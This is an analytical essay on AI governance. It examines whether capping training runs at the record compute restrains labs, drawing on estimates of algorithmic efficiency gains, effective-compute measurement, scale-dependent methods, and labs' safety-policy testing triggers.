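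Companies also act as if compute matters. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, in effect betting that computing power will remain important. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. In the post that disclosed how little compute most Claude models needed, Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

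Much of that money pays for things other than the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

AI research needs both ideas and the compute to test them. If labour stayed the same and research compute quadrupled, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of the acceleration, and that AI's share falls below half once this growth is taken into account. On this account, research compute strongly predicts which lab will advance the frontier, but a lab could quadruple its experiments every year without ever breaking the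 largest-run rule.

A better argument for the rule is that some efficiency gains depend on large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At about 10¹⁵ operations, using the Transformer was equivalent to having roughly six times the compute. At 10¹⁷ the factor was 28, and the researchers extrapolated a factor of 91 at the scale on which the Transformer was introduced in 2017. A lab confined to small runs would have gained much less from the invention. Better methods are therefore not simply a substitute for compute, but this does little to support premise 1, because the largest-run rule lets a lab train right up to the record and get nearly all of the benefit.

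The claim about longer periods is harder to assess. The leading models of 2026 are far better than GPT-4, and the largest runs have grown. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's published figures as confirmation that pretraining keeps improving, and Mowshowitz dates the latest improvement from GPT-5.3. But neither separates the effect of more compute from that of better methods, and the Claude figures suggest that better methods account for much of the improvement. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a leading model of September 2026 would have needed about 2.6 × 10²⁷. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a twenty-fifth of that.

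Even a strong long-run link between compute and capability would not be enough for the rule. Compute is enough to rank a model trained with 10²³ operations against one trained with 10²⁶, because no plausible difference in method makes up for a factor of a thousand within a few years. But a lab near the frontier has to compare its run with one that may be only twice as large. If Nesov's estimate is right, one year's improvements at one company had the same effect as tripling compute, which is enough for the smaller run to produce the more capable model. The lab can't predict which model will be more capable from the sizes of the two runs unless it also knows how efficient its methods are compared with the record-holder's.

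## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A lab that obeys the largest-run rule can still build more capable models by improving its methods, and the faster methods improve, the weaker the rule becomes. Researchers measure this improvement through algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates of the yearly improvement range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. Even a rate near the bottom of that range makes the rule a weak limit within a year or two.

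### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed for the same performance:

g = C_old / C_new

If the old method needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain is 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots capability against training compute and shows an improvement as a shift of the whole curve to the left by the factor g. A lab can then reach the same capability with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute to get a model that would have taken four times as much with the old method. A lab already at the limit of the largest-run rule will want the more capable model.

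Efficiency gains multiply as long as they don't overlap. Five separate improvements that each cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 together cut it by a factor of 5.4, so a lab can make rapid progress without any single breakthrough. Some important improvements, including the Transformer, yield different gains in small and large training runs, so no single factor describes them at every scale.

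### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from the architecture, the design of the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out the switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017 and 2018 as having made a huge difference. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on any earlier one, and the computer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once.

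Others come from the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. The basic rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses the same step size for every parameter. The later AdamW adjusts each parameter's step size using a running record of how strongly that parameter has been affecting the error. Training a language model usually takes fewer steps with AdamW than with SGD.

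Labs also reduce the compute they need by choosing their data better. Text scraped from the web contains many copies of the same passages, and a model learns little from training on a passage for the twentieth time. If a lab removes the duplicates, it can use that compute to train on new text.

Finally, a lab can divide its compute better between parameters and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 · N · D FLOP, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Until 2022, labs favoured large models, following the Kaplan scaling law. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, although the formula gives similar totals for Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) and Gopher (5.0 × 10²³ FLOP).

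A lab can make a correction like Chinchilla's only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites this correction and the removal of duplicate training data as examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Progress will slow unless research effort grows fast enough to compensate, as it seems to have done so far.

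### Three estimates

The standard historical estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They took a scaling law for pretraining loss and added a term for the passage of time. In a simplified form, with t as the number of years and r as the yearly gain, it is:

L = E + k · (r^t · C)^(−α)

They then looked for the constants that best fitted the losses of real models. If models of a given size and training set kept improving over the years, r had to be greater than 1. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls this the canonical paper on the subject and summarises its result as about threefold a year. The total gain over eleven years was a factor of about 22,000, or 2.5 a year.

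That estimate is now mostly of historical interest because it covers only the period before reasoning models appeared. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used test results instead of loss, fitting the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the paper's original scale, the best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

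They then had to work out how much of this improvement came from larger runs. Epoch AI's summary of the paper describes combining the capability scores with data on training compute, so as to separate the effect of compute from that of better software. The result was that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The arithmetic behind an estimate of this kind can be written as:

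yearly gain = 10^(m / b)

Here m is the capability gained in a year at fixed training compute, and b is the capability gained from ten times the compute at a fixed date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold in a year, m / b is 0.78, so a year of better methods adds about three-quarters as much capability as a tenfold increase in compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got a much higher figure from models of 2023 to 2025. It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, it identified the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute requirement fell. The requirement fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments could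 lose the ability to restrain AI, therefore gives the published range as 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the yearly gains suggest, because researchers estimate an exponent, m / b. A threefold gain corresponds to an m / b of 0.48 and a 60-fold gain to 1.78, so a less than fourfold difference in the exponent produces a twentyfold difference in the yearly gain. For the same reason, small errors matter. If researchers overestimated the benefit of compute, b, by 20%, they would estimate a true sixfold yearly gain as about 4.5-fold.

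Much of the difference probably arises because some studies measure pretraining loss and others measure benchmark scores. Better pretraining improves both, but reinforcement learning and other post-training, which have improved greatly since 2023, raise only benchmark scores. On Ho and colleagues' scale, for example, o1 scores above GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had more pretraining. A study of pretraining loss would not measure any of the gain from o1's reinforcement learning.

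Benchmark scores, by contrast, can overstate efficiency gains, because a developer can tune its models to familiar tests. But they are still more relevant than loss for judging whether a lab has refrained from advancing the frontier, because the frontier is a level of capability and users never see the loss.

MIRI also measured catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later developers need to reach a capability level already reached by others. This can be faster than progress in the best methods. Suppose the best methods could reach some level with 10²⁵ FLOP, but the first lab to get there uses worse methods and needs 4 × 10²⁵. If the best methods improve tenfold over the next year, a lab that uses them will need only 10²⁴. The compute requirement appears to have fallen 40-fold, but a factor of four of that comes from the first lab's worse methods.

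A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also appeared, argued that this had happened. He said two models drove the results, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, he expected the method to give results similar to earlier work. The post's author replied that compute requirements also fell steeply at capability levels where neither model played a part, citing slopes that correspond to between 16-fold and 26-fold a year. The commenter found those figures reasonable for benchmark scores, though perhaps slightly high. His objection therefore weakens the 60-fold estimate much more than the 16-fold one.

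Labs' choices about compute can bias the other estimates too. Parker Whitfill raised this problem with the 2024 estimate in a 2025 note. A lab decides how much compute to use partly based on how good its methods are, which outsiders can't observe directly. If the labs with the best methods also do the largest runs, some of the benefit of their methods will look like a benefit of compute. That makes b too large and the estimated yearly gain too small. If labs with poor methods compensate with larger runs, as Whitfill thinks Meta and xAI did, the bias goes the other way. Labs don't publish enough about their methods for anyone to be sure which effect is larger.

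For a lab already near the frontier, sixfold a year seems the best single figure. It is based on fairly recent models and on the compute needed to reach a given capability, and it doesn't depend on how much compute the first model to reach each level wasted. A lab that starts well behind could improve faster by copying what others have already worked out.

Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress affects forecasts of AI progress as well as the largest-run rule. Tadepalli used simulations to study whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

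### Whether progress has sped up

All of these estimates use data from 2025 or earlier, and some evidence suggests that methods have improved faster since. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. That would be roughly true even at the older rate. If methods improve sixfold a year while training compute grows fourfold, methods account for 56% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share somewhat higher, at perhaps 60 or 80%. For Claude the share may be higher still, given how little compute most of the 2026 models needed.

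METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence of acceleration. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people full-time, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the company's use of AI. On 12 September, partway through the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive publicly urged the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

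Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

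In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when Anthropic's latest internal models are included. He thinks someone looking only at public models could have argued that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its own index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline. The comparison period therefore wasn't slow for the industry as a whole, and any acceleration since then is in addition to the one Epoch AI found.

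METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

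METR measured growth in scores, and converting that into a yearly efficiency gain requires assumptions. Suppose that scores rise with the logarithm of the product of compute and efficiency, and that before October 2025 compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, so the product grew 24-fold. If progress then became 1.9 times as fast, the product would grow by a factor of 24^1.9, or about 420, each year. If compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would grow about 105-fold. With the estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9, efficiency would grow about 21-fold.

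These figures are crude, and 105 is hard to believe as a lasting rate. But they show that a seemingly modest change in how fast scores grow can imply a very large change in efficiency. Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress would be a much better guide. METR saw them, but Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence, saying it wanted to avoid accelerating other developers. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusion, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

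Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

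The two findings are compatible, since they concern different companies and Anthropic may get more out of its AI systems. Both companies have an interest in how fast they appear to be moving. METR's assessment carries more weight because outsiders made it, despite the redactions. In any case, Google's finding is about acceleration, and constant sixfold yearly improvement in methods would produce the same steady rise in its index. Improvement at that rate is already a problem for the largest-run rule.

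### Eighteen months at the same size

Suppose a lab limits every training run to 10²⁶ FLOP for 18 months, and the record is higher than that throughout. If its methods improve sixfold a year, its total gain is:

6^1.5 ≈ 14.7

At the end, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the lab's starting methods. The lab has never broken the largest-run rule, or even exceeded its own largest previous run. If it had kept its methods the same and increased its compute fourfold a year, the usual pace for the industry, its effective compute would have grown only eightfold.

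If the yearly rise of 14 points in the best score on Epoch's index reflects a 24-fold yearly increase in compute multiplied by efficiency, a factor of 14.7 corresponds to roughly 12 points. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released 14 months apart, differ by 20 points.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on which estimate is right. The last column of this table shows how long a lab would need to match an existing record model using one-third as much training compute, if both labs started with equally good methods.

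| Yearly gain | Gain over 18 months at a fixed size | Time to match the record model with a third of its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 12 months |
| 6 | 14.7 | 7 months |
| 16 | 64 | 5 months |
| 60 | 465 | 3 months |

Even at the lowest rate, the lab passes that model after a year. It will still be behind the frontier if its rivals have meanwhile improved their methods just as quickly and kept doing larger runs. But if they have paused or improved more slowly, it can take the lead while obeying the rule.

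The lab's methods won't improve by themselves, however. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the growth of efficiency depends on how much compute a lab uses for experiments. With g as the efficiency multiplier, X as experimental compute, and β and λ as positive constants, the relationship is:

dg/dt ∝ g^(1−β) · X^λ

Because β is positive, each percentage improvement is harder than the last, so the lab has to keep increasing X to maintain a constant yearly rate of improvement. If it held both its experiments and its training runs at their current scale, progress would gradually slow. But the largest-run rule doesn't limit experiments, so the lab can keep scaling them up.

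Barnett concludes that if governments ban training runs above a certain size to prevent dangerous models, they will have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods let developers train the same models with less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 7 × 10²⁴ after 18 months to block the same models. The limit in the largest-run rule can never fall, because it is set by the largest run so far.

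## Effective compute and the comparison of labs with different methods

Effective compute is one way to repair the largest-run rule, because it counts better methods as if they were extra compute. A model's effective compute is the training compute that a fixed reference method would need to match it, so it rises when a lab makes its runs larger or more efficient. Under the repaired rule, a lab shows restraint if none of its models exceeds the existing record for effective compute. A lab that held its runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for 18 months while its methods became 15 times as efficient would break this rule, unless the record had risen as much in the meantime.

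### Finding a model on the reference curve

The calculation starts with a training method, the reference R, and the curve that relates its pretraining loss to its training compute:

L_R(C) = E + k · C^(−α)

Researchers train models of several sizes with R and fit E, k and α to the results. They then measure the loss L_M of the model they want to assess, on the same text, and find the point on the curve with that loss. The model's effective compute, C_R, is the compute at that point:

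L_R(C_R) = L_M, and therefore C_R = (k / (L_M − E))^(1/α)

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the reference method would need 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the same loss. The model's effective compute is then 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculation uses only the model's loss and the reference curve, so an outsider who had both could work out the effective compute even if the lab kept its training compute secret.

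The answer is hard to check, though, because the lab would have to train a model with an outdated method and six times the compute of its newest one. In practice, researchers fit the curve to much smaller runs and extend it. If the reference method's loss levels off above L_M, no amount of compute is enough to reach L_M, and the model's effective compute on that reference is undefined.

The same calculation works with measures other than loss. Ho and colleagues built their capability scale from benchmark results without assuming anything about how capability depends on compute. Researchers could therefore plot the reference method's capability scores against compute and find the amount of compute that matches a new model's score. The result would also include the model's gains from reinforcement learning.

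But the scale reduces each model to a single number, and labs' models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than its overall score predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Anthropic's effective compute would therefore look higher on an index that included more programming.

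### How the reference changes the size of a lead

Take two models, A and B, and suppose that B's removable error, L − E, is 90% of A's. (Researchers usually call this quantity reducible loss.) The constant k cancels, and the ratio of their effective compute is:

C_R(B) / C_R(A) = (1 / 0.9)^(1/α)

For the same models and losses, B leads by a factor of 8.2 if the reference method's exponent α is 0.05, but by a factor of 2.9 if α is 0.10. With the smaller exponent, each extra operation reduces the reference method's loss by less, so more operations are needed to make up the same difference in loss.

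This matters if the rule includes a tolerance. Suppose a lab promises to stay within four times the record effective compute, to leave room for measurement error, and A holds the record. B breaks the promise under the first reference but not under the second. Neither reference is wrong, since each could accurately describe a real training method. The lab would have to name its reference before training B, because afterwards it could pick whichever gave the answer it wanted.

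The choice of reference curve doesn't affect which of two models has more effective compute. Loss falls as compute rises on any reference curve, so the model with the lower loss always has more. A rule with no tolerance, which counts any lead as an advance, therefore gives the same verdict on every reference curve, as long as everyone measures loss on the same text. But a lab with such a rule doesn't need effective compute, because it could compare the losses directly without fitting a curve. Effective compute adds an estimate of the size of the lead, and that estimate depends on the reference curve.

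The estimate of E, the error that no amount of compute removes, can matter just as much. Two research teams fitted curves to the same data from DeepMind's Chinchilla work and got 1.69 and 1.8 for E. If A has a loss of 2.00, B has a loss of 1.97, and α is 0.05, B's lead in effective compute is a factor of 7.7 when E is 1.69 and 26 when E is 1.8. Refitting α along with E would offset some of the difference, but the best models have the least removable error left, so a small mistake in E distorts their scores the most.

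### Testing schedules at AI companies

AI companies adopted effective compute to decide when to test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2023) introduced it in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to track this through measures such as loss on a test set.

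The policy required new tests every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic wanted the tests to trigger a warning when a model had only about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering the warning and not be tested again until its effective compute had quadrupled. It would then have about two-thirds of the dangerous amount, which left some room to stop.

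Anthropic had trouble putting this into practice. In its review of the policy's first year, included on a page about the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin and could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), dropped the sixfold margin. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time trigger from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also narrowed the definition, so that a K-fold increase in effective compute now meant an improvement in a *pretrained* model equivalent to training the baseline model with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix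 of datasets in areas such as programming and science, but called the method an open research question and said the company might replace the measure altogether.

Fine-tuning, better prompting and software that lets models act as agents fell outside this definition. Anthropic had no metric for them, so it counted six months' worth of such improvements as enough to require new tests. That was a reasonable stopgap in 2024, but a test of restraint that couldn't measure these improvements would be seriously flawed today, when labs put so much of their compute into reinforcement learning.

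The fourfold trigger also attracted criticism for its timing. The LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition had been met. It asked for a firm commitment to full tests at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy disputed this reading in the comments.

A less noticed provision of the 2024 policy comes closer to a rule about the frontier. If Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would pause pretraining of any other model with comparable or greater capabilities, defined as "1x or more" in effective compute. This is the repaired largest-run rule, except that the limit is one of Anthropic's own models instead of the best model in the world. Because the rule has no tolerance, the choice of reference wouldn't affect the result,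 whereas it could change whether a model met the fourfold trigger.

Other companies set similar triggers. OpenAI adopted its first framework for catastrophic risks in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. Under that framework, OpenAI was to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The three companies chose factors of two, four and six for much the same purpose, which suggests that nobody had a strong argument for any particular number.

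None of these triggers appears to be in force now. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still included the assessment stage that contained Anthropic's trigger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer lists that stage in its contents. OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have dropped their fixed multiples in the second versions of their frameworks, both from 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework again because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does use compute thresholds, but those are the legal thresholds for raw training compute.

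### The multiplier shortcut

A lab can avoid fitting and extending a reference curve by taking the raw compute of a run and multiplying it by an estimate of how much better its methods have become:

effective compute ≈ m · C

Here m is a compute-equivalent gain that the lab has measured somewhere, often in small experiments. Anthropic used this shortcut in the same 2024 policy that contained the more careful definition. To estimate a normal year of progress, it multiplied the gains from training compute (4.2-fold), algorithms (2.8-fold) and post-training (threefold, by an informal estimate) to get about 35-fold. Two years of such progress in a single year would be a gain of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, which was one of the policy's thresholds for dangerously fast AI research.

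The July 2026 policy gives a similar but less extreme example, in which threefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency produce a ninefold "effective scaleup", and doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold one. Anthropic now defines the threshold in terms of aggregate capabilities, so these figures only illustrate it.

The shortcut gives the right answer if the separate gains multiply and m is the same for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions, and neither held up well.

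### Gains that don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which inventions produced the estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

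| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of representing the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Rescaling numbers before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimiser | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes alone cuts the compute a lab needs by less than half, and together they save less than the product of their individual gains. When the team reverted four components at once to approximate an early Transformer, the modern version was 1.33 times as efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected from the individual results. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with an expected 21.7 times.

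The team compares this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine will probably run worse than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so you would overestimate how much engines have improved. Similarly, an old component may do worse in a modern Transformer than it did among the components of its own time. A lab that adds up its progress from single-change experiments will therefore tend to overstate its effective compute.

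Gundlach and colleagues used figures from other research for the gains they did not test, which were a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers. Even if these multiply fully with the 7.9 they measured, the total is about 76. The historical estimate is 290 times larger than this total, which covers the gains they could find in small models.

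### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing factor may come from improvements that save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs. To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues express compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), instead of a single number. If an old method uses C operations, the new one matches its performance with C / f(C) operations. An improvement that saves the same proportion at every size has a constant f. If f rises with C, the multiplier a lab measures depends on the size of its experiment.

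The team trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. For Transformers without the later improvements it was 0.089, close to the modern value. So the post-2017 changes had shifted the curve by a roughly constant factor, while the switch from LSTMs to Transformers had made it steeper. Setting the two fitted losses equal gives:

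f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times as large. Within the range the team tested, the advantage rose from 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one.

The gain from the Chinchilla correction also depended on scale. The old and new recommendations gave similar results near the sizes researchers had used to derive the Kaplan scaling law, but the results diverged as runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the published formulas instead of running new experiments.

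For notable models of 2023, estimated at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, replacing LSTMs with early Transformers improved training efficiency by an estimated factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and changes that don't depend on scale by 2.6. Together these make a factor of about 3,360. The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The historical gain is 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 that better data or many small inventions could explain.

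The total is very uncertain. The team ran its final experiments on eight chips over three days and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. Making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, gives a range of 485 to about 36,000 for the total.

The LSTM curve may also be unreliable. Little has been published on how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve their results at larger sizes. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam-type optimisers for Transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with the right settings. Earlier research on scale dependence was also mixed. Some studies found that changing the architecture barely affected the exponent, while one on speech found a steeper curve for Transformers than for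 LSTMs.

The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, since the team observed it growing within the range it tested. The evidence for the figure of 352 is much weaker, but the growth alone is enough to undermine the multiplier shortcut.

### Fast progress and no progress from the same models

Because gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the method used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer, in which every parameter is active for every token, stays at a factor of two. The measured rate of progress against the ordinary Transformer is therefore zero.

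Both figures describe the same models. Over the series, the developers train larger models but make no new discovery. The LSTM falls further behind the Transformer at larger sizes, so some of the apparent progress in methods comes from the larger training runs.

Effective compute also includes growth in raw compute, so it rises whichever reference is used. If raw compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it had for notable models, effective compute grows 4.1-fold a year measured against an ordinary Transformer and about 6.7-fold against an LSTM. After three years, the two estimates of the models' progress differ by more than a factor of four.

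The measured exponents make the earlier example with models A and B plausible. If B has 90% of A's removable error, it leads in effective compute by a factor of 4.8 on the LSTM curve and 3.1 on the Transformer curve. If the rule allows a fourfold lead, B's developer would break it under the LSTM curve but comply under the Transformer curve.

An up-to-date reference is the more sensible choice, because no frontier lab is considering training an LSTM. But the up-to-date reference changes every year, and each change alters the size of the leads that labs have already reported.

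### When small tests rank two labs wrongly

Labs test new methods on small runs because large ones are expensive. Suppose lab A's methods give a gain of 3 over the reference at every size. Lab B's methods give 1.5 in runs of 10²² FLOP and 6 in runs of 10²⁶. If B's gain follows a power law between those sizes, the comparison looks like this:

| Size of each lab's run (FLOP) | Lab A's gain | Lab B's gain | More efficient lab |
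|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| 10²³ | 3 | 2.1 | A |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 3 | equal |
| 10²⁵ | 3 | 4.2 | B |
| 10²⁶ | 3 | 6 | B |

Both labs now train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ and B's is 6 × 10²⁶. Using the multipliers from their smallest experiments, A calculates its effective compute correctly, but B calculates only 1.5 × 10²⁶. If A's model holds the record, B has broken the repaired rule while believing that its effective compute was half the record.

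This error gets the order wrong, because the multipliers come from other, smaller models. In the earlier example with models A and B, changing the reference altered the size of the lead but not the order, because the comparison started from the finished models' losses. Lab B would discover the mistake only after training its model, by comparing the model's loss with that of lab A's model.

B could do better by testing its methods at several scales. Runs at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP would show the gain rising from 1.5 to 3, and B could extrapolate to 10²⁶. Any serious lab would probably do this before committing to a large run. However, the trend might not continue, and B would still need to know how A's gain changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that some methods could reduce performance in small runs but improve it in large ones. A lab that screened its ideas at 10²²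 FLOP would discard such a method, while a lab with more compute for experiments might find it.

### Measuring again every few months

A lab can reduce the problem by frequently measuring its gains on models close in size to its latest ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that AI companies already do this. Davidson, like Tadepalli, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without much more hardware. This would be less likely if much of the measured progress in methods came from larger runs.

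He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3. To see how much of this depended on the larger run, it then trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The result matches what the 2025 methods would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain at constant size is 2.5.

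The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, and it could be much larger over a longer period. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts gives a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. But if a company compares its new methods with those of a few months earlier, compute has had little time to grow. Davidson concludes that scale dependence barely inflates the companies' figures. This conclusion depends on his guess about how they measure progress, and he asks them to publish data that would show whether the guess is right.

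For judging restraint, Davidson's gain of about 3 is the right measure of how far the 2026 model advanced, because that model did use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. His figure of 2.5 is more relevant to a lab that keeps its training runs at a constant size. Such a lab may progress somewhat more slowly than the usual estimates suggest, because those estimates come from years in which runs were growing. If the sixfold yearly gain were too high by the same proportion as in Davidson's example, the true gain would be 4.5-fold. Over 18 months, the lab's effective compute would then rise 9.5-fold instead of 14.7-fold, which is still a large advance.

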